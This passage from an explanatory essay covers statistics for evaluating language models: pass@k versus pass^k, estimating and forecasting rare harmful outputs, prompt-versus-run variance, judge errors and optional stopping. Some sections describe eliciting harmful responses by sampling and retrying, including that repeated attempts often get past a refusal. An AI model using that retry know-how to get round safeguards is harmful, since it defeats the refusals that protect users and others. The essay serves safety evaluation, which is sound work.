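Kaur also argues that a clean result on a benchmark can be stronger evidence than a single harmful response. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, a clean result over 520 prompts favours the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One harmful response also favours the lower rate, by about 7 to 1, because a rate of 1% would normally produce five. When the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean result favours the lower one by only 1.3 to 1, and one harmful response favours the higher one by 1.5 to 1. At such rates, either result over 520 prompts is only weak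 evidence for distinguishing a model from one that is twice as safe.

### At least one success, or all successes

Evaluators of coding models and agents often summarise repeated runs with *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds, or *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed. For a single probe with underlying rate p,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

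With a success rate of 0.5 per run, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds (pass@5) is 97%, and the chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 3%. Pass@k became common in code generation, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of customer-service agents, proposed pass^k because each customer gets only one attempt and the company needs every attempt to go well.

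Pass@k therefore suits the claim that a behaviour is possible, including cases where someone can retry at will. If a model gives a certain response in 1% of runs, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting it at least once. Pass^k suits the claim that people can depend on the behaviour.

The choice of metric can change which model ranks first. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) gave agents 507 business tasks and ran each task 20 times. Kimi-K3 solved 93.9% of tasks at least once, more than any other model, but its pass^20 was only 17.6%. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass^20, at 47.5%. GPT-6 Astra came fifth by average success rate and second by pass^20. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that pass@k describes repeated attempts by the present model and doesn't predict how it will do after training. A high pass@k therefore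 doesn't show that further training would make the occasional successes routine.

To estimate these quantities from c successes in n runs, *τ-bench* uses

$$\widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

The first formula gives the share of possible sets of k runs, drawn from the n observed, in which every run succeeded. The second gives the share with at least one success. Both estimates are unbiased, meaning they are correct on average over many experiments, but for a single probe they can be very unstable when k is close to n.

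Ten runs of one probe give almost no information about pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds in eight trials in a row. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents, gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials. Its estimated pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. If the agent's true success rate were 0.8, however, that chance would be 0.8⁸, or 16.8%. The estimator would average 16.8% over many ten-trial experiments, but any one experiment can only give zero (seven or fewer successes), 2.2% (eight), 20% (nine) or 100% (ten). The exact 95% interval for the success rate after 8 successes in 10 trials is 0.44 to 0.97, so pass^8 could be anything from 0.2% to about 80%.

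When k equals n, the estimate for one probe is 1 if every run succeeds and 0 otherwise. It becomes informative when averaged over many tasks. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) ran GLM-5.3-Flash three times on each of 48 analytical tasks, and the model succeeded at least once on 54% of them and all three times on 31%.

Verifying a high pass^k also takes many runs when k is large. To claim with 95% confidence that the next k runs will all succeed with a probability of at least 0.9, a researcher has to show that the underlying success rate is at least 0.9^(1/k). This takes about 28.4 × k runs without a failure, or 285 runs for a claim about the next ten and 2,844 for the next hundred.

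### Estimating behaviours too rare to see

Some behaviours matter at rates far below 1%, because millions of people use the same model. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five small open models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when they took one response to each, always choosing the most probable token. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request at temperature 1, it responded harmfully at least once to 74%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

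The larger figures depend heavily on the automated judge's accuracy. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, it would flag at least one response for 63% of requests even if the model never did anything harmful. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges are fallible.

Their main contribution is a way to estimate these rates with fewer runs, called *importance sampling*. They make an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activations, sample responses from that version, and weight each harmful response by how much less likely the original model was to produce it:

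$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{original}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unsafe}}(x_i)}\, h(x_i)$$

Here h is 1 if the response xᵢ is harmful and 0 if it isn't. If the unsafe version produces some harmful response with probability 1/10 and the original with probability 1/100,000, that response counts as one ten-thousandth of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues report that 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 ordinary runs would produce no harmful responses 95% of the time. In most cases the results agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary runs, though that benchmark is noisy too. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 10,000 runs would yield about ten harmful responses, and the exact 95% interval would run from 0.05% to 0.18%.

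Other recent methods also concentrate effort where the behaviour is more likely. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model but periodically shift their budget towards partly written responses that seem likely to lead to the behaviour. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, search for harmful responses to a fixed prompt and add up the probabilities that the model assigns to them. If the judge is right, the total can't exceed the true rate, so it is a lower bound without statistical error. Ordinary sampling can't provide a lower bound above zero until the behaviour appears.

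These methods need access to a model's internal workings, which outside researchers rarely have for commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) presents a method that works through a provider's ordinary interface and estimates how often prompts from a stated distribution produce severe behaviour. The paper claims accuracy only in the range where ordinary sampling could check the results. There is little evidence at still lower rates. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, but in very small models with one to four layers. At those rates, some established estimators often find no example and return zero.

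### Forecasting from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, a project led from Anthropic, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) ask how bad the worst prompt will be when a model receives far more prompts than its developers tested. They first estimate each test prompt's *elicitation probability*, the underlying rate at which that prompt produces the behaviour. Most of these probabilities are tiny, and the forecast depends on how quickly the largest ones grow as the number of prompts increases.

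Jones and colleagues transform each probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score decreases roughly linearly as the score rises. They fit a line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it to the share of prompts that corresponds to deployment.

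Suppose, for example, that one test prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. With ten times as many prompts, the exponent has shrunk from 6 to 4, which is two thirds of its size. If the line continues, the exponent shrinks to 2.67 for one prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for one in 100,000. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then 10^(−1.78), or about 1.7%, although the worst of 1,000 test prompts had a rate of only 0.01%.

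The test of the method used 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts made from 100 to 1,000 prompts were compared with the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50). If those two figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

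The forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, which Jones and colleagues acknowledge is doubtful when attackers adapt to the model. They also note that a line fitted to ten points is sensitive to which prompts happened to be in the test set, and that their deployments were at most a thousand times larger than their tests.

The method also reduces the number of prompts needed more than the number of runs per prompt. Three runs per prompt can only give estimates of 0, ⅓, ⅔ or 1, which are too coarse to show how the tail behaves. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues avoided sampling by calculating the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model's token probabilities. When they counted any response that contained a key piece of dangerous information, they needed at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 prompts. In 75%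 of cases, those forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would elicit that information more than half the time.

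## Repeating one prompt and trying new ones

With 59 successes in 59 runs, a researcher can claim that a model flags a planted error more than 95% of the time, but only for the report and the wording of the request she tested. Suppose the model always notices errors in 60% of financial reports and never in the rest, perhaps because it adds up short tables and skips long ones. If she picked one of the 60%, she would get 59/59, and 590/590 if she kept going. Her lower bound on the success rate would approach 1, even though the model misses the error in the other 40% of reports.

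Three runs of one prompt have the same limitation, since it takes at least two prompts to see how the success rate varies between them. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), a study of the values that language models express, shows how much more stable results can be across repeats than across wordings. With only three runs, its two summary statistics had standard deviations under 0.03. But when the prompt for GPT-5.1 was paraphrased, the value profiles from the different wordings had a rank correlation of only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at temperature 0.7.

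Whether repeating one prompt is enough depends on the claim. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, a model's performance on a fixed set of questions, from *generalized accuracy*, its performance on the wider population of similar questions. The same data can show a significant difference between two models in benchmark accuracy and none in generalized accuracy. Likewise, "the model flags the error in this report" is a claim about one prompt, while "the model flags errors in financial reports" is about a population of prompts. To test the broader claim, the researcher has to specify which reports and wordings it covers and sample from them.

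### Why new prompts usually beat repeats

Suppose she draws n prompts at random from that population and runs each one T times. Prompt i has its own underlying rate pᵢ, and the average of these rates over the population is μ. The *between-prompt variance*, σ_b², is the variance of the pᵢ. The *within-prompt variance*, σ_w², is the average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), which is how much a single run's score of 0 or 1 varies around its prompt's rate. The success rate over all nT runs then has variance

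$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

To see why, take the average score on one prompt over T runs. It differs from μ partly because the prompt is easier or harder than average, which contributes a variance of σ_b², and partly because T runs give only an estimate of the prompt's rate, which contributes σ_w²/T. These errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over n prompts divides the sum by n.

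If she does B runs in total, then nT = B and the second term is σ_w²/B however she divides them. The first term shrinks as n grows, so if new prompts take no extra effort, she should run B different prompts once each. The table shows 60 runs with an average success rate of 0.7, σ_b² = 0.139 and σ_w² = 0.071.

| Prompts | Runs of each | Standard error of the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 37 percentage points |
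| 3 | 20 | 22 |
| 12 | 5 | 11 |
| 20 | 3 | 9.0 |
| 60 | 1 | 5.9 |

A single run would have a standard error of 46 points, so 59 repeats of the same prompt only reduce it to 37.

For scores of 0 and 1, σ_b² + σ_w² = μ(1 − μ), the variance of a coin toss with probability μ. One run on each of n random prompts is therefore equivalent to n tosses of one coin, and the run counts for a single probe also apply here. If the model succeeds on all 29 randomly drawn prompts, each run once, the researcher can claim with 95% confidence that its average success rate across the population is above 0.9.

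Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, give the same formula and apply it to a budget of 400 runs. They calculate that running 100 questions 4 times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 questions 40 times each. Their example assumes that σ_b² is five times σ_w², a higher ratio than they found in any of their own experiments, but at the lowest ratio they measured, about 0.44, the reduction would still be 61%.

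A new prompt can contain a new report or a new wording of the question about the same report, and one of these changes may matter much more than the other. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated evaluations on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance, and differences in wording for 2.7%. Running one wording three times per question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on new questions first, and on new wordings only once the questions ran out.

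### What three runs of one prompt are worth

The intraclass correlation, the between-prompt share of the total variance, is written ρ:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

Substituting it into the variance formula gives the *effective sample size*, the number of single runs on separate prompts that would estimate the across-prompt rate equally well:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nT}{1+(T-1)\rho}$$

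Three runs of one prompt count as three runs of different prompts if ρ is 0, because every prompt then has the same success rate. They count as only one if ρ is 1, because every prompt then always succeeds or always fails. At ρ = 0.66, the value in the table above, they count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.66), or about 1.3. A hundred runs of one prompt would count as about 1.5, and more runs could never raise the count above 1/ρ, which is about 1.52.

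In the programming experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the median ρ was 0.744, so 495 runs (five on each of 99 problems) were equivalent to about 124 independent ones. An interval that treated all 495 as independent was about half as wide as it should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, it was about twice as wide as necessary, because it counted fixed differences in difficulty between the problems as noise. With intervals suited to new problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

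Mustahsan and colleagues at the AI search company You.com measured ρ for agents. They ran most models 64 times per question on questions from GAIA, which require reasoning and tools, and on 50 questions from FRAMES, which require combining facts from several documents. ρ ranged from 0.30, for GPT-4o on GAIA's hardest level, to 0.77, for GPT-5 on its easiest. At those values, three runs of one question provide about as much information as 1.9 and 1.2 independent runs, respectively. GPT-4o scored 22.7% over 3,392 runs on the 53 easiest GAIA questions, with a 95% interval from 14.0% to 31.4%. Treating those runs as independent would have given a misleadingly narrow interval, from 21.3% to 24.1%.

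Mustahsan and colleagues report that estimates of ρ settle after 8 to 16 runs per question for structured tasks, and after 32 or more for complex reasoning. These figures probably overstate the number of runs needed, because they calculate the between-question variance from each question's average score, which still contains σ_w²/T of run-to-run noise. Their estimate of ρ therefore starts too high and falls as T, the number of runs, grows. For GPT-4o on the hardest level, this bias alone would produce estimates of about 0.48 with two runs, 0.35 with eight and 0.31 with 32, and they report 0.43, 0.34 and 0.31. Zhou and colleagues subtract the noise. In their data, two or three runs on half the problems predicted ρ for the other half with an average error of about 0.1, compared with 0.08 when they used all five runs.

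Mustahsan and colleagues also treat a higher ρ as a sign of a more consistent agent, though an agent with a higher ρ can vary more between runs. On the hardest GAIA level, GPT-5's ρ was about twice GPT-4o's, but the published figures imply that its variance within a question was also about twice as large. GPT-4o's results varied less because it failed 93% of the time.

Those correlations are for different questions, and they may differ for rewordings of a single question. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models for uses of a plastic bottle, with ten versions of the request and 100 runs of each. Their figures imply that, within one model, the choice of prompt accounted for about 82% of the variance in how original the ideas were, but only 31% of the variance in how many ideas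 the same responses listed. Three runs of one prompt would therefore give about as much information as 1.1 independent runs for originality and 1.9 for the number of ideas. Some of the ten versions added a persona or a worked example, so rewording alone might matter less.

### How many wordings to test

*ReliableEval* gives a procedure for choosing how many wordings of a prompt to test. The evaluator sets a tolerance and an acceptable chance of exceeding it, for which the paper suggests 0.01 and 10%. She lists changes that preserve the prompt's meaning, such as paraphrased instructions or reordered answer choices, and runs a reference model on many random combinations of them (100 in the paper). She treats the average over all these combinations as the true score, then draws many smaller subsets of each size and checks how far their averages fall from it. The required number is the smallest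 size at which 95% of subsets are within the tolerance. She then tests every model on that many variants and reports the average and spread of the scores.

The required number differed between datasets and between models. On the paper's datasets, the number for Llama-3.1-8B was a safe upper limit for Llama-3.3-70B, so a small model may be enough for planning. The procedure tests subsets of variants against the full set of 100 that contains them, a weakness it shares with Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues' comparison of one run with three. This overlap makes the measured error about 5% too small with 10 variants and 29% too small with 50.

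If a model's benchmark score has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points across wordings, the normal approximation gives about 16 wordings for a tolerance of 0.01. A single probe can vary much more, because a benchmark score averages over hundreds of questions or more. If the probe's success rate has a standard deviation of 0.3 across wordings, the same tolerance would take about 3,500 wordings, even if the researcher knew the rate for each one exactly. A tolerance of 0.1 would take about 35.

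An average across wordings can also hide how much a model's correctness depends on the wording. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) recommends also reporting how often a model is right on every wording of a question and how often it is right on at least one. These measures are similar to pass^k and pass@k for repeated runs.

### When repeats are the better choice

New prompts are rarely free. The researcher has to find another report, plant an error and check that nothing else in the report gives it away. If a new prompt costs $c_p$ and a run costs $c_r$, Zhou and colleagues show that the best number of runs per prompt is

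$$T^* = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{\sigma_b^2}\cdot\frac{c_p}{c_r}}$$

At ρ = 0.66, three runs per report are optimal when preparing a report costs about 17 times as much as running it once. The exact number of runs matters little, because precision changes slowly around the optimum.

The researcher also needs at least two runs of some prompts to separate the two kinds of variance. *Brittlebench* (2026), which measures sensitivity to changes in prompts, ran each version of a question only once, and it describes its estimate as an upper bound because the estimate may include run-to-run noise. Repeating only some prompts can be enough. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) divides a fixed budget between new tasks and repeats, and uses the disagreement between repeats to narrow the interval. With 1,100 outputs per model configuration on a coding benchmark, its intervals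 were typically about 31% narrower than those from uniform random sampling.

If the claim is about one exact prompt, σ_b² is irrelevant and every run should use that prompt. This applies to a company that ships a product with fixed instructions, or to someone checking whether a published jailbreak still works. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compares this case to a driving test whose questions are public, where the aim is to answer only those questions.

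Repeats are also necessary when a study measures variation itself. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran harmful requests under 20 combinations of random seed and temperature to see whether models refused consistently. For Llama 3.1 8B, one run matched the majority verdict of all 20 on 92.5% of prompts, and three runs did so on 95%. But a majority verdict can hide instability. If a model refuses 11 times out of 20, the prompt counts as refused, yet someone who tried five times would have about a 95% chance of getting an answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found diminishing returns for estimating failure rates after about 20 to 50 runs per prompt. Even at 50 runs, a rate near one half has a standard error of 7 percentage points.

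Repeating prompts can also be the better choice for comparisons. When two models answer the same questions, much of the variation in difficulty between questions cancels out, so run-to-run noise makes up a larger share of the remaining variation. Wang found that it typically made up most of it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging over repeated answers reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from about 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4. The same reasoning applies when the researcher compares each doctored report with its original.

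The benefit of repeating a prompt depends on whether the difference is stable across runs. In 2026, engineers at the job site Indeed compared five small models' answers with and without step-by-step reasoning. On mathematics questions, ρ for the difference was 0.02 for Qwen 3 8B, and five runs narrowed its interval by more than half, but for Gemma 3 12B, ρ was 0.89 and five runs narrowed the interval by only 3%.

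### Errors that every run shares

The variance formula leaves out mistakes that affect every run in the same way. If the model adds a stock warning to every summary and the judge counts it as a detected error, the researcher will get 3/3, then 300/300, and the same result on new reports. If the scorer shifts the success rate by an amount b, the expected squared error is

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nT}$$

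More runs reduce only the last term, and more prompts only the last two.

In Indeed's experiment, Llama 3 8B's measured accuracy on biology questions fell from 63.6% to 46.2% with step-by-step reasoning because the scoring program could not find an answer in 31% of the step-by-step responses, compared with 2% of the direct ones, and marked them all wrong. The interval for the difference excluded zero by a wide margin, but the drop is not evidence that reasoning made the model worse at biology, because accuracy among responses with a readable answer was about 67% with reasoning and 65% without. In most of the unreadable biology responses, the model failed to answer and instead said it was ready for a question it had already received.

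A scoring error can also look like sensitivity to wording. One of Messing's MMLU prompts omitted the instruction to answer with a letter, so the length limit cut off many responses. Counting those as wrong would have raised the share of variance attributed to prompts from 2.7% to 70%. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) excluded changes of answer format from its robustness measure after tracing an apparent format effect on one benchmark to its own evaluation software.

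A second judge can expose some of these errors. Messing, whose salary for this work came from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, analysed its safety benchmark AILuminate with three judge models. Differences involving the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the average safety score, while repeated runs accounted for less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three prompts instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%. But disagreement doesn't reveal which judge is right, and judges can make the same mistake. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' yes-or-no verdicts were highly stable when the wording of their instructions changed, but stable verdicts can still be wrong, as when a judge always counts a stock warning as a detected error.

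To find such errors, the researcher has to compare the judge's verdicts with answers she trusts, for example by reading a random sample of transcripts herself. If she reads 59 runs that the judge marked as successes and agrees with every verdict, she can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of the judge's success verdicts are wrong. Each of the 59 runs should come from a different report, because a judge that misreads one run of a report will probably misread other runs of it.

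## What happens when runs stop because the results look good

The run counts so far assume that the researcher fixes the number of runs in advance. In practice she sees the results as they arrive. She would stop after 3/3, but after 2/3 she may feel that three runs were too few and make two more. This becomes *optional stopping* if she stops because the results look good and then analyses them as if she had planned that number of runs.

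Suppose a model flags a planted error half the time, and a researcher calls the behaviour verified after 3/3 successes. She will wrongly verify it in 12.5% of experiments. If she also makes two more runs after 2/3 and accepts 4/5, she adds 3/8 × 1/4, or 9.4%, for a total of 21.9%. Most of that increase comes from accepting one failure, because a test fixed at five runs that accepted 4/5 or more would pass the model 18.8% of the time. Stopping at 3/3 adds the other three percentage points, from experiments that would have failed the next two runs.

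Other habits are worse. She might discard a disappointing block of three runs and start again. With up to four blocks, the chance that at least one is 3/3 is 1 − (7/8)⁴, or 41%. Or she might keep going until she sees three successes in a row. A sequence without such a streak ends in a failure followed by zero, one or two successes, so the number of these sequences at each length is the sum of the previous three numbers: 1, 2, 4, 7, 13 and so on, up to 504 for ten runs. The other 520 of the 1,024 possible ten-run sequences, or 51%, contain a streak.

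| Rule for calling the behaviour verified | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 | True rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/3 | 2.7% | 12.5% | 73% |
| 3/3, or 4/5 after 2/3 | 4.4% | 21.9% | 93% |
| 3/3 in any of up to four blocks | 10.4% | 41% | 99.5% |
| Three successes in a row within ten runs | 15.5% | 51% | 99.5% |

The last column shows that a good model almost never fails under these rules, which makes them tempting. But without a limit on the number of runs, any model with a nonzero chance of flagging the error will eventually pass the streak test. A model with a rate of 0.5 passes after 14 runs on average, and one with a rate of 0.1 passes after 1,110.

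Stopping when the results look good also weakens the lower confidence bound. A model with a true pass rate just below 0.368 scores 3/3 in 5% of experiments, which is why 0.368 is a 95% bound. The same model produces at least one 3/3 block in four attempts 18.5% of the time, and a streak of three within ten runs 26% of the time. A researcher who waits up to ten runs for a streak and then quotes 0.368 therefore has a 74% bound.

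### Testing after every run

Medical statisticians met this problem decades earlier, because doctors running a trial also see the results arrive patient by patient. Peter Armitage, who designed many of the early sequential trials, explains in the James Lind Library's *The evolution of ways of deciding when clinical trials should stop recruiting* that the usual formulas for error probabilities apply to a single analysis. In *Repeated Significance Tests on Accumulating Data* (1969), Armitage, McPherson and Rowe studied how far the error rate rises if someone tests after every observation and stops at the first significant result. They calculated the rise exactly for outcomes that are either successes or failures.

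Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduced those calculations with 10,000 simulated experiments per setting. The true rate was 0.5, and each test checked for a difference from 0.5 in either direction at the 5% level.

| Maximum number of runs | Chance of a false "significant" result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.7% |
| 20 | 10% |
| 50 | 17% |
| 100 | 23% |
| 150 | 26% |

Repeated testing does little harm in the first ten runs because the earliest tests can't reject anything. Even 5/5 isn't significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test, since a model with a rate of 0.5 gives five identical results 6.25% of the time. With larger batches, even the first test can produce a false alarm. The James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis* describes a scenario in which ten looks at the data raised the error rate from 5% to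 nearly 20%.

A milder version can happen with the plans for showing that a rate is above 0.5, which required 5/5, at least 7/8 or at least 9/11. Used alone, each plan passes a model with a rate of 0.5 at most 3.5% of the time. If the researcher starts with the first plan and moves to the next whenever the results fall short, her chance of a false claim is 6.3%. The excess is small, but her chance of a false claim keeps growing if she extends the series, and it approaches 100% if there is no limit on the number of runs.

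### Nine successes and three failures

So far the stopping rule has mattered because the error rates were long-run frequencies, which depend on the rule. Many statisticians deny that those frequencies measure the evidence in the data at hand. The standard example is in Lindley and Phillips's *Inference for a Bernoulli process (a Bayesian view)* (1976).

Suppose two researchers each run the same probe twelve times and get nine successes and three failures, in the same order. The first had planned to stop after twelve runs, and the second had planned to stop at the third failure, which came on run twelve. Both want to know whether the underlying success rate is above 0.5, so they calculate a *p-value*, the probability of a result at least as favourable as theirs if the rate is exactly 0.5.

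For the first researcher, results at least as favourable are 9, 10, 11 or 12 successes in twelve runs:

$$\frac{220+66+12+1}{2^{12}} = \frac{299}{4096} \approx 0.073$$

For the second, they are nine or more successes before the third failure. This happens whenever the first eleven runs contain at most two failures:

$$\frac{1+11+55}{2^{11}} = \frac{67}{2048} \approx 0.033$$

Only the second researcher can claim at the 5% level that the model flags the error more often than not, even though both have identical transcripts. The researchers differ only in what they would have done if the runs had gone differently.

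### The case for ignoring the stopping rule

*The Likelihood Principle* (Berger and Wolpert, 1988) defends the *stopping rule principle*, which says that the reason for ending an experiment doesn't affect what its data show about the unknown rate. Berger and Wolpert trace it to the statistician George Barnard, who proposed it in the 1940s because he didn't want an experimenter's intentions to affect the conclusions. Leonard Savage recalled that when Barnard explained it to him in 1952, he was shocked that a statistician could propose something so obviously wrong, but he later became one of its best-known defenders.

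If each run succeeds with probability p, a particular sequence of nine successes and three failures has probability p⁹(1 − p)³. A stopping rule determines, from the results so far, whether another run takes place, but it doesn't change the chance that a run succeeds. Both researchers' sequences therefore have the same probability at every value of p. Counting all the orders in which the results could have come multiplies that probability by 220 under the first plan and by 55 under the second, but these constants cancel when we compare two values of p. A Bayesian who starts from a uniform prior gives a 95.4% probability to a success rate above 0.5 in both cases.

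For the principle to apply, Berger and Wolpert require that the reason for stopping not depend on the unknown rate p once the data are known. This condition fails if a colleague who has seen fifty other runs of the probe tells the researcher not to bother with more, because the advice carries information about p.

They illustrate the alternative with a scientist who brings a statistician 100 measurements. The average lies two standard errors from zero, which is significant at the 5% level. But the scientist says he would have taken 100 more measurements if the result had not been significant. Because that plan allows two tests, the threshold rises to 2.18 standard errors, and his result no longer counts. He takes the extra measurements and reaches 2.2. The statistician then learns that he would continue if his grant were renewed, so whether his data are significant now depends on the funding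 agency's decision.

### The replies

Defenders of error rates accept that intentions matter and don't find this odd. Error Statistics (2025), the philosopher Deborah Mayo's blog, argues that someone who tests repeatedly should report the probability of getting at least one significant result by the time she stopped, which grows with each test. On this view, the second researcher's plan matters because it changes how often her procedure would mislead her.

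Fletcher (2023), in *The Stopping Rule Principle and Confirmational Reliability*, states the objection without relying on p-values. In one of his examples, the rate is either 0.5 or 0.6, and the experimenter stops as soon as the data favour 0.6, which happens once successes outnumber failures, or after seven observations. If the true rate is 0.5, the experiment ends in favour of 0.6 about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the experimenter always makes seven observations. Under the stopping rule principle, this difference has no effect on how strongly a given set of results supports 0.6. Fletcher doesn't expect to persuade the principle's supporters, but he argues that they have to accept this consequence openly.

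The example is less alarming than the 73% suggests, because the evidence is weak when the runs stop. A single success favours 0.6 over 0.5 by only 1.2 to 1, and the other stopping points favour it by less, so a Bayesian who reports those odds claims very little. Strong misleading evidence is harder to produce. De Heide and Grünwald (2017) note in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians* that if the hypothesis under test is a single value, such as 0.5, and is true, Bayesian odds that start even have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 to 1 against it, whatever the stopping rule. The fixes in the next section rely on this limit.

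Armitage had raised a harder case, in which an experimenter continues until a 95% interval excludes some value. This will eventually happen even if that value is the true one, so a Bayesian with a flat prior, who ignores the stopping rule, will exclude the true value every time. Berger and Wolpert reply that a flat prior is wrong for anyone who finds that particular value plausible. Suppose the experimenter stops at 5,100 successes in 10,000 runs, which is two standard errors above one half and significant at the 5% level. A Bayesian who gives even odds to "exactly 0.5" and "some other rate, all equally likely" will still find that the result favours exactly 0.5 by about 11 to 1.

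### How much depends on the prior

Under that reply, the protection is only as good as the prior. Suppose the researcher with the planted error uses a uniform prior and stops once she gives a 95% probability to a rate above 0.5. Within ten runs, she can first reach that level at 4/4, 6/7 or 8/10. If the true rate is exactly 0.5, she will do so 11% of the time. A uniform prior gives that exact value zero probability. If she had instead given it a 50% probability and spread the rest uniformly, 4/4 would have led her to a 74% probability of a rate above 0.5, rather than 97%.

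De Heide and Grünwald studied the same weakness by simulation, in reply to the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder, who had shown that Bayesian odds remain accurate under optional stopping. Among his simulated experiments that ended with odds of 3.5 to 1 for a hypothesis, it was true about 3.5 times as often as its rival. Rouder drew the true effects in his simulations from the prior. De Heide and Grünwald repeated this with a common default prior and then fixed the effect at one plausible value, a fertiliser that makes wheat grow to 1.3 metres instead of 1. The stated odds were then somewhat wrong with a fixed sample size, and much too high on average when the simulated researcher stopped at 10 to 1 or after 25 observations, whichever came first.

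They conclude that optional stopping is harmless for a Bayesian who really believes her prior, but risky for one who picked it for convenience. To test belief, they offered several Bayesians a bet based on the Jeffreys prior, which underlies the Jeffreys interval that Brown, Cai and DasGupta recommend for small samples. The bet pays 11 cents if the rate is within 0.01 of 0 or 1, and costs a dollar if it is between 0.49 and 0.51. The prior makes the extreme values ten times as probable as the middle ones, so the bet is favourable to anyone who believes the prior, but most refused it.

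The Jeffreys prior also depends on the stopping rule, which undermines the claim that the rule is irrelevant. De Heide and Grünwald mention the rule in the table above, stopping at three successes in a row. The prior is proportional to the square root of the information expected from the experiment, and under this rule, with no limit on runs, a model with a tiny success rate would need an enormous number of them. The prior therefore puts so much weight near zero that its total is infinite, so it is no longer a probability distribution. Someone who plans to stop on a streak can't simply use the Jeffreys interval for a fixed number of runs and call the result Bayesian.

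The Bayesian answer to optional stopping is a good one for a probe if the prior has a basis, such as how often similar probes succeed. With a default prior and three to ten runs, the choice of prior can affect the conclusion as much as the data do.

### What both sides accept

Neither side allows the researcher to keep making runs until she likes the result and then quote the 0.368 bound. Berger and Wolpert warn that an experimenter who stops once the results are favourable can go badly wrong if she then relies on measures based on long-run error rates, such as a confidence bound. They would have her give up the bound, while Mayo would have her adjust it. Fletcher points out that both sides also think stopping rules matter in designing an experiment, because they affect its cost and its chance of reaching the right answer.

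Neither side objects to early stopping in itself. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that ends an evaluation when the estimate is precise enough, whether the score is good or bad. In nine test settings with about 2,000 planned trials each, the tool would have skipped between 57% and 97% of the trials and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The full evaluations included the trials in the shortened ones, so this shows only that the later trials changed the score little. Early stopping can also miss a rare behaviour, because a long series of failures makes the estimate look precise. The tool therefore requires an interval five times narrower when the estimated success rate is below 1%, though none of the nine settings had a score that low.

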